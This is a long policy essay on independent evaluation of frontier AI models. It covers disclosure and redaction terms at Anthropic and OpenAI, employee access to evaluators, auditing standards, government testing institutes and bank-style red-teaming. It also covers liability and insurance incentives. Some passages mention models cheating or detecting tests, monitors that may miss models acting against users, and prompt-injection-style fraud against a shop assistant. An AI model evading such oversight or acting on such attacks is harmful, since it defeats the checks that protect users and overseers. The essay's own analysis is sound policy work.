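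The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November. It states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published a longer study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

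So Anthropic left the critical review by Jurkovic and colleagues alone, even though it had a veto, but cut important evidence from the November study, where it had a weaker right. This is probably because the review drew only on a risk report, whereas the study drew on research data that would be valuable to a competitor. A company's past restraint is therefore a poor guide to what it will do when an evaluator sees more sensitive material.

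The terms announced in October limit Anthropic more. It cannot veto METR's reports, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the announcement, lists customer data, privileged legal communications and information about model architecture among them. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the redacted content. The November review came out three weeks after the announcement but under the broader right, perhaps because the work had begun earlier.

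OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction matters a lot because no outsider can check those models later.

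Transluce can appeal first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. This helps protect against a manager who wants to suppress a finding, but a part of OpenAI still makes the final decision.

OpenAI can also request delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company's principles for assessors included time to fix findings before publication. A delay is reasonable for a flaw an attacker could use the next day, but much less so for a finding that a model lies to its users, who could protect themselves if they knew. A fixed maximum delay would help, because otherwise a company can put off publication until the launch is over by continuing to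 work on fixes.

All these agreements rely on the evaluator's right to say that something is missing, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency". This right stops a company from passing off a heavily cut report as a complete one, but readers still have to take the evaluator's word for the rest. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can keep a client's books private partly because other accountants know what a proper audit involves. AI evaluators are still working out what a proper evaluation involves, so they need other people to see and criticise their evidence.

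### What employees may tell an evaluator

Evaluators often learn more from talking to a company's engineers than from reading its documents, which contain only what the company chose to write down. An engineer might mention, for example, that a monitor has been broken for a month. The rules for these conversations are among the most disputed parts of OpenAI's programme.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo Research may speak to OpenAI employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research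 group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These rules can matter a great deal to a company's staff. A month earlier, on 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute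 this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Nobody outside the dispute can settle it without seeing what the researchers sent and what the policy allowed. Both sides could be partly right, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid. Whoever is right, anyone at OpenAI who wants to tell an evaluator about a problem now has reason to wonder whether they will lose their job for it.

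One advantage of the approved list is that the people on it know they may talk. But an employee who isn't on the list and has noticed something alarming can't discuss it with Apollo in any detail without the company finding out, and that employee may be the person Apollo most needs to hear from. It would be better to let any employee speak to an evaluator in confidence about safety, and to make the evaluator responsible for keeping trade secrets out of the report, a duty evaluators already accept when they sign the contract. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to this, though encouraging employees to talk is not the same as promising that they won't suffer for it.

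### What host and tester owe each other

Under the rules of engagement that Sinha and colleagues recommend, the host must give testers legal protection and make repairs on the agreed timetable. Testers must stay within the agreed scope and withhold their findings for as long as the timetable requires.

Evaluators who work inside an AI developer need a few more commitments from it. The developer should keep the tested version of the model available, since developers replace models quickly and nobody can repeat a test on a version that is gone. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the developer appoint one person to coordinate the work. Otherwise, evaluators may lose weeks of a short project finding out whom to ask for access.

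Testers have to protect what they see. Charnock and colleagues recommend methods that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of which files each visitor opened, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not take them away. Testers should also disclose financial and personal ties to the host. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI approved, which it declined, and how that affected the conclusions. This duty is useful because testers owe it to the public as well as to the host.

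Both sides also need to know who can stop a test, which is less obvious when an evaluator works in the developer's offices with the developer's tools. The rules should name someone on each side who can stop a test without the other side's permission.

### Three attempts at a standard

Each of these agreements is negotiated privately, so evaluators and researchers have started to propose common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for independent evaluations, has published AEF-1, a list of minimum operating conditions for them. One condition is that evaluators have sufficient technical access to assess the characteristics under evaluation. Another, according to Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, is that evaluators publish and follow a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. This makes it easier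 to compare evaluations, but "sufficient" is vague, and a developer and an evaluator who want the project to go ahead both have a reason to interpret it loosely.

Charnock and colleagues try to be more specific. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't say exactly what that means. They propose three levels:

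- AL1 is "black-box" access with minimal information. Evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning.
- AL2 is "grey-box" access with substantial information. Evaluators can also see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word.
- AL3 is "white-box" access with comprehensive information. Evaluators can examine the whole model and retrain it to see what it could do.

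The paper matches the levels to three phrases in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The lowest level is therefore called "best practice", which could mislead a reader who sees it in a company's report.

The November agreements don't fit neatly into these levels. Transluce has mostly black-box access to the models, but it can also read internal tests, thousands of words of raw reasoning and the company's safety arguments. Goodfire can look inside the models, but mainly reports to OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues designed their scheme for tests of dangerous abilities, where the model is the main subject. For questions about a company's conduct, an evaluator may learn more from the documents and the people than from the model's internal numbers.

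Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions, protects its models from theft and uses them internally. They propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit justifies. AAL-1 reflects the best that AI companies were doing when the paper appeared in January 2026, and they recommend it as a starting point for all advanced models. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at its risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

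METR's work at Anthropic seems to be moving towards AAL-2. Transluce's pilot has access to documents, but it covers only one part of OpenAI's testing for six weeks. It may produce excellent evidence on that part, but it can't support a claim that OpenAI as a whole is safe.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that audit conclusions expire. An audit may become misleading within days if the developer changes the model, so each report should state the conditions under which it still holds, and a new release or a serious incident should trigger another review. To stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency, it recommends standard contracts, a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That body would be modeled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

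### Leaks, costs and too few evaluators

Giving outsiders deep access creates a risk of leaks. They learn how a developer's safeguards work and how to get past them, and an evaluator that works for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Attackers also target outside organisations. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models from it in March and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident revealed anything sensitive, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

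METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Embedding evaluators at the developer should reduce the risk of leaks further, because they can work on the developer's own machines and the data doesn't have to leave the building. The risk of leaks is therefore a better reason to embed evaluators than to oppose outside testing in general.

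Cost is less of an obstacle for developers than for evaluators. A company has to spare staff to supervise visitors and answer their questions, and a longer evaluation may hold up a release, but donors pay for much of the rest. METR runs on donations, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Refusing a developer's money protects an evaluator's independence, but it also means charities pay to check some of the richest companies in the world. Brundage and colleagues want more research into other ways to pay. One possibility is a levy on developers, with a neutral body distributing the money so that no company can punish an evaluator by ending a contract.

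The shortage of good evaluators is harder to fix. METR and Apollo Research both tested o3 for OpenAI in 2025 and are among its embedded assessors in 2026. METR also has a team at Anthropic. Few people have the right skills, they tend to know one another, and developers want them too. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before making it an embedded assessor. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

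Gyges (2026) draws a harsher conclusion in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. This is a strong point about how independent METR looks, and probably about its blind spots too. But applying the accountants' rule today would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work, and METR's reviews of Anthropic don't seem lenient.

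Narrow access can undermine even an independent evaluator's work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo said it might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions. Apollo can at least say this in public, which a strict NDA would have prevented.

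Gyges's other objection is that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it was willing to accept the bad publicity. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners stationed inside large banks, but a bank can't remove these examiners, because they work for a regulator with legal powers.

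## Which tests should governments run or require?

A US agency crash-tests new cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where the government has largely trusted the industry to police itself. A government could do similar work for AI by running tests itself, requiring developers to have their models tested, and setting standards for the testers.

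A government needs scientists and access to models to run tests, a law and somebody to enforce it to require them, and some agreement on what a competent test looks like to set standards. It can do one of these jobs well and another hardly at all. Britain has a respected testing institute but no law that makes developers submit their models to it, while California has a law on AI safety but no testing institute.

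### What the British and American institutes do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, tests advanced models before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. AISI also wrote Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use. But AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it can test only what developers agree to share, for as long as they allow.

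The American counterpart also relies on voluntary agreements. It is part of the Commerce Department and was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Fortune (2026) reported that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

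Governments can test AI models using classified knowledge that companies don't have. A developer can hire biologists to judge whether a model's answer looks dangerous, but it can't compare the answer with secret information about which step in making a weapon people usually fail at, or which software flaws a hostile state already knows about. Without that information, testers may worry about an answer that would help nobody and overlook a dull technical detail that would help a great deal. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because much of the relevant science is secret by law and a company can't easily write its own test questions. The US National Nuclear Security Administration therefore began testing one of Anthropic's models itself in 2024.

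According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, CAISSI leads the government's unclassified evaluations, focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and works with the defence and intelligence agencies. The agreements of May 2026 also allow tests in classified environments (AI Law Wiki, 2026). If a developer's engineers lack security clearance, they may learn that a model failed in these tests but not which answer was dangerous, which makes the flaw harder to fix.

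### How Britain lost access for 17 days

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies". The White House may not have been the only obstacle, since Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

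The Trump administration then reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models. Access had returned after 17 days. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a 17-day gap can easily cover the whole period between a model's completion and its launch.

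The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since asked for a firmer arrangement. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of any statutory power over access to models and of any power to halt a release. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's.

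A law requiring tests would help, but its reach would be limited. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer facing conflicting demands from the British and American governments could then launch late in Britain or not at all. AISI would also still have no access to models that the company only uses internally. The law would be most useful against a developer that wants British customers and objects to the tests only because they are inconvenient.

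### The White House framework

The American government's own reviews are based on the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects government networks, uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The order does not create a licence or any other mandatory approval. Its tests cover only hacking, so a model could pass this review and still be dangerous in biology.

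Officials finalised the detailed framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Companies could see it, and Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended a meeting about the draft on 4 August. An official told The Next Web that just because the material wasn't classified was no reason to "broadcast" it to everyone. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to hand over the key ones.

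A company might also wonder how voluntary the framework is, since the government has other ways to restrict the models of a developer that declines a review. In June the government used export controls to temporarily take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market. The same month, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

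Critics object to the combination of secrecy and informal pressure. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, complained of "secret, voluntary rules" for the world's most important technology. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) makes the fullest case, arguing that a government evaluation is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims, but people can't rely on that opinion without knowing who gave it, what criteria they used, and what they concluded. People may suspect favouritism when the government approves a model and political punishment when it blocks one. Londoño accepts that some details could help attackers and should stay secret, but sees no such reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating it.

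This objection applies more strongly to procedure than to the tests themselves. Published test questions could end up in a model's training data, which would make the test unreliable, and a hostile state could learn from them what the NSA considers dangerous. Publishing even the exact threshold might help a developer aim just below it. But an attacker would gain little from knowing how long a review lasts, how a company can challenge the result or how a trusted partner qualifies. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's published criteria for sorting AI systems by risk.

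The order also has the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on developers for money because their outside work is restricted. The proposal would provide a second opinion without publishing anything secret. It would do less to protect against political pressure, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors.

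### What the law now demands of developers

The United States came closer to a legal duty with an executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Service, which advises Congress, warns that the voluntary scheme of 2026 may leave gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the reviews are too short.

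The EU's AI Act contains the clearest testing duty in force. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations. The duty has applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when it took effect. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

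The Act lets a developer use its own staff for the adversarial testing. However, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. British MPs want roughly this power, and AISI has no comparable power.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter goes further than the Act by normally requiring signatories to bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators. A developer may go without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is realistic, given how few good evaluators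 there are, but it lets a shortage weaken the rule just when many companies need evaluators.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside evaluators, and then follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire outside evaluators, so a company could probably comply by reporting that it used none. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a large developer could easily afford.

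New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. The law places its oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. That may be a sensible home, since financial regulators have more experience than anyone else of requiring companies to pay for simulated attacks on their own systems.

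### How regulators test a bank

In 2014, the Bank of England launched CBEST, a scheme in which hired attackers try to break into important British financial firms. Central banks in the EU published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) made such tests compulsory for selected firms from January 2025. Regulators call the method threat-led penetration testing because each test is based on the criminals or hostile states most likely to attack that firm.

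Suppose a supervisor selects a large bank that handles payments for millions of people. A few employees, called the control team, know about the test, but the staff who defend the bank's network do not. A specialist firm then investigates who might attack the bank and how. It might report that a certain criminal gang steals passwords from suppliers and waits for weeks before moving any money. Testers imitate that gang against the bank's live systems, which DORA requires them to do for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that one strong defence doesn't stop them from finding weaknesses further in. Afterwards the testers and defenders go through the attack together.

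| Question | EU firms under DORA | UK firms under CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the test? | The supervisor, normally at least every three years | The regulators ask a firm to take part |
| Who pays? | The firm | The firm |
| Who is qualified to test? | People with proven skill, insurance, and certification or a formal code of conduct; the largest banks must use outsiders | Companies that CREST, an industry body, has accredited for CBEST |
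| Who sees the report? | The firm; the supervisor receives the main findings and the repair plan | The firm and its regulators; the Bank of England publishes common weaknesses without naming firms |
| Who checks the repairs? | The supervisor, which also certifies that the firm ran the test properly | The regulators, through their normal supervision |

Under DORA, the bank pays the testers, which would normally raise the suspicion that it is paying for a favourable report. That is harder here because the test is mandatory, the testers must be qualified, and the supervisor sees their findings. The reports are kept secret, and few people object. DORA's rules on who must be tested and who may do the testing are public, so anyone can criticise them. The White House has kept both its rules and its results secret.

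### Where the comparison with AI fails

A test every three years suits a bank, whose main systems change slowly, but OpenAI launched several models in September 2026 alone. An AI regulator would have to tie tests to major releases and serious incidents instead, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits.

Investigators preparing a test of a bank's security can study a long record of real thefts and break-ins. Nobody has a comparable record of people using AI models to make biological weapons, and much of the best evidence on who might try is classified. For the most serious risks, a government would therefore have to supply the threat model, or at least check the one that private testers propose.

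Repairs are also harder to confirm in AI systems than in banks. A bank can close the account that the attackers used and show the supervisor that it no longer works. An AI developer can usually only make an attack less likely to succeed, so a supervisor would need to set an acceptable success rate and a number of attempts. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws do this.

AI developers need more outside pressure than banks do, but they face less. A bank has some reason to want a tough test because it suffers much of the damage itself when thieves steal from it. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who have no contract with the developer. A bank can't operate without a licence, and its supervisor can restrict its business. The American executive order creates no such licence for AI models. The EU comes closest to having a bank supervisor's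 authority, because the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk.

Still, some of the banking method carries over well to AI. Developers can already give testers a leg-up by providing a version of the model without its safeguards. As in banking, the regulator could order the test, the company could pay for it, and people who have met a public standard could carry it out, but AI has no such standard.

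### What the institutes tell other testers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of ten governments and public bodies, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Kenya. In 2026 it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance covers tests that a computer can score and expressly excludes red-team exercises.

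Much of its advice would improve a red-team exercise anyway. Evaluators should record whether a model's safeguards were on or off, and describe any jailbreaks they tried. If a language model scores the answers, they should compare a representative sample of its scores with human judgements. They should check transcripts for signs that the model cheated or detected that it was being tested. They should also keep full logs and record the exact model version so that others can check the result. The guidance notes that the EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to show that their evaluations are sound in themselves, that the results hold outside the test, and that others can reproduce them.

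Some of the advice does not transfer to red-teaming, however. Under the guidance, evaluators should refine their prompts on about 70–80% of the test items and report results only on the rest. If the furniture shop's testers had 100 refund scenarios, they would develop their attacks on about 75 and measure success on the other 25. This would show how well an attack works in scenarios the testers had not prepared for. But a real fraudster needs only one scenario that works and can spend a month perfecting an attack on it, so the shop also needs to know the testers' best result after preparation. A red-teaming standard would have to require both figures.

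The guidance is also about how to test, whereas a bank supervisor asks who the testers are, what they have done before and whether they carry insurance. To fill this gap in Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help set the requirements for testing in critical fields, and that the UK Accreditation Service, which already checks laboratories and inspectors, could certify the firms that meet them. This would give companies a list of acceptable testers and make it harder to pick a lenient one.

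The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes what other members of the network have written on narrower problems. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding dangerous material, such as test data on biological weapons. Its position is close to what Londoño wants from the White House, and the institute is a government body that handles such material itself.

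### Capture, scarce skills and politics

Regulators sometimes come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call capture. CAISI's mandate exposes it to this problem. It describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Its evaluators may be honest, but an agency that both tests American companies' models and defends their interests abroad has a reason to dislike findings that would embarrass them in front of foreign regulators. AISI could develop a milder version of the problem if it took up Cavanaugh and Camilleri's other proposal, to help British testing firms win business. Having a separate body certify those firms would reduce the conflict.

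Governments also struggle to find and keep the right people. AISI has recruited well despite paying less than private companies. CAISSI has done worse. In April 2026 it hired a director and dismissed them within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. A law requiring many more tests would make the shortage worse for everyone, at least at first. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. For governments, this suggests spending their own scientists' time on tests that depend on classified knowledge and leaving most of the others to qualified outsiders.

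Political interference is harder to guard against. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported in June that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing the evaluations. By November, according to ABC News, it had stopped publishing its research and its staff were informally reporting to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. A White House official gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that its findings could be softened to please the industry.

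There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. But the centre's website still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported instruction to stop. If a government publishes its tests of foreign models and keeps those of domestic ones private, people will reasonably see the published ones as trade policy. A rule fixed in advance could require an unclassified summary of every evaluation, whichever country the model came from, within a set time after release. This would protect the testers as well as the public. Like the crash-test agency, the centre couldn't choose which results to publish after seeing them.

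## What would make a company pay for tests that may embarrass it?

Laws on testing, including an Illinois law that will soon require outside audits of safety practices, leave developers a lot of choice about how hard to look for flaws. A company that has met its legal duties still has to decide whether another test is worth the money, and that depends largely on who would bear the losses if nobody ran it.

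### When a worthwhile test doesn't pay

Suppose a red-team exercise on a new model would cost its developer $2 million and has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw. If the flaw stays in the model, it will cost the developer $4 million in emergency repairs and lost business. It will also cost other people $20 million, for example because criminals use the model to defraud them. Assume for simplicity that the developer can fix the flaw for free once it knows about it.

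The test would save the developer an expected $1.2 million (30% of $4 million), which is $0.8 million less than it costs, so a developer that considers only its own finances won't pay for it. But the expected saving for society, including the developer, is $7.2 million (30% of $24 million), more than three times the test's price.

If the courts made the developer pay half of other people's losses, the flaw would cost it $14 million, the expected saving would rise to $4.2 million, and the developer would gain $2.2 million by testing. However, the test also produces a written report, which the victims' lawyers could use in court. If that report added $3 million in expected legal costs, the developer would lose $0.8 million by testing, the same as before it faced any liability, and would stop testing.

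The courts would need to shift about 63% of the outside loss to the developer to make the test worthwhile, but only about 13% if the record carried no legal cost. Making it legally safer to write findings down may therefore do as much good as making developers pay for more of the harm.

In practice nobody knows these numbers before the test. The people who set the budget have to guess how likely a flaw is, and if they want to launch on time, they may prefer a low guess.

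### Liability and the written record

Companies take liability seriously. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to their most advanced models. Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start, and OpenAI retreated after a public backlash. The episode suggests that OpenAI expected liability to be expensive, but it doesn't show that the threat of lawsuits makes developers test more.

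Liability alone may not be enough, for two reasons. Victims have to show that a particular model contributed to their loss, which is hard if the attacker used several models and kept no records. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so liability works least well for the catastrophes people worry about most. A developer worth $50 billion has little financial reason to treat a flaw that could cause $500 billion of damage as worse than one that could cause $50 billion.

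Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can deter developers from documenting risks, because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the same fear may explain why some developers don't respond to reports of jailbreaks, although outsiders can't tell whether the cause is fear or an understaffed safety team. The developer in the example fixes the flaw it finds, but real tests also find lesser problems that a company decides not to fix, and those would interest a plaintiff's lawyer most.

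A record can also protect a company, as lawyers advised after the Hugging Face breach, but mainly if it shows that someone acted on the findings. A company that expects to ignore some findings has the strongest incentive not to record them. Strict liability would weaken that incentive, because a claim would depend less on what the developer knew.

### Smaller penalties for companies that report their own faults

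Another way to make records less dangerous is to reduce the penalty for a company that finds a fault through its own tests, reports it promptly and fixes it. In the example, the developer would start testing again if this cut the expected legal cost of the record by a little over a quarter, from $3 million to below $2.2 million.

The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a policy of this kind in the 1990s. A company that discovers a violation through its own audits, discloses it quickly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of a fine, though the agency may still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify. The approach is largely untried with AI developers, so there is little evidence of how they would respond.

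A discount is only worth having if the full penalty is large. California's maximum of $1 million per violation leaves little room for one. Even waiving it completely would close the $0.8 million gap in the example only if the developer had thought a fine at least 80% likely. The EU's fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, leave far more room. A regulator also can't normally promise that victims won't sue, so it can remove only part of the risk that a record creates.

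If the discount were very generous, a company could release a model carelessly and confess later. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith safety research and audits, provided that auditors follow established best practice and the protection is narrow enough to avoid a "liability gap". A discount for developers needs similar limits. It should reduce the punishment for faults that a company reports, but the company should still have to compensate anyone those faults have harmed.

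### What customers and insurers can demand

A customer can ask for evidence of testing before signing a contract. The developer in the example needs a little over $0.8 million in extra profit to make the test worthwhile, and one large contract could supply that.

But customers mostly want to protect themselves. The furniture shop wants to know whether a fraudster can trick its assistant into paying refunds. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger make a chemical weapon, because the shop is unlikely to be the victim. Market pressure should therefore produce more testing for fraud and data leaks than for the most serious misuse.

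Governments are an exception because they buy technology and are also responsible for public safety. Brundage and colleagues want them to include audits in their purchasing rules, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defence. Such rules could influence developers that no testing law covers. They would work badly if an agency waived them to get a particular model, or accepted an audit report without checking its contents.

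An insurer has a more direct interest in good tests, because it will pay some of the claims. It can refuse cover or charge more for a poorly protected model, and it can hire specialists to interpret test reports that a furniture shop wouldn't understand. But insurers have asked governments to decide on exclusions for AI risks, and an insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to pay for tests of it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly and to require the developers they buy from to have explicit cover for AI-related risks. Two of these authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in that recommendation. The recommendation still seems sensible, though insurers don't yet have a long record of claims to help them price rare disasters. Insurers also depend on liability law, because a developer that nobody can successfully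 sue has less to insure.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

A public ranking can make a weakness embarrassing before it has harmed anyone. On 29 July 2026, FAR.AI, a Berkeley research nonprofit run by Adam Gleave, launched a leaderboard of AI models. It compares them by how much an attacker would have to spend to get past their safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one. Customers can learn from this whether the model has improved, but not whether a rival's model is much safer.

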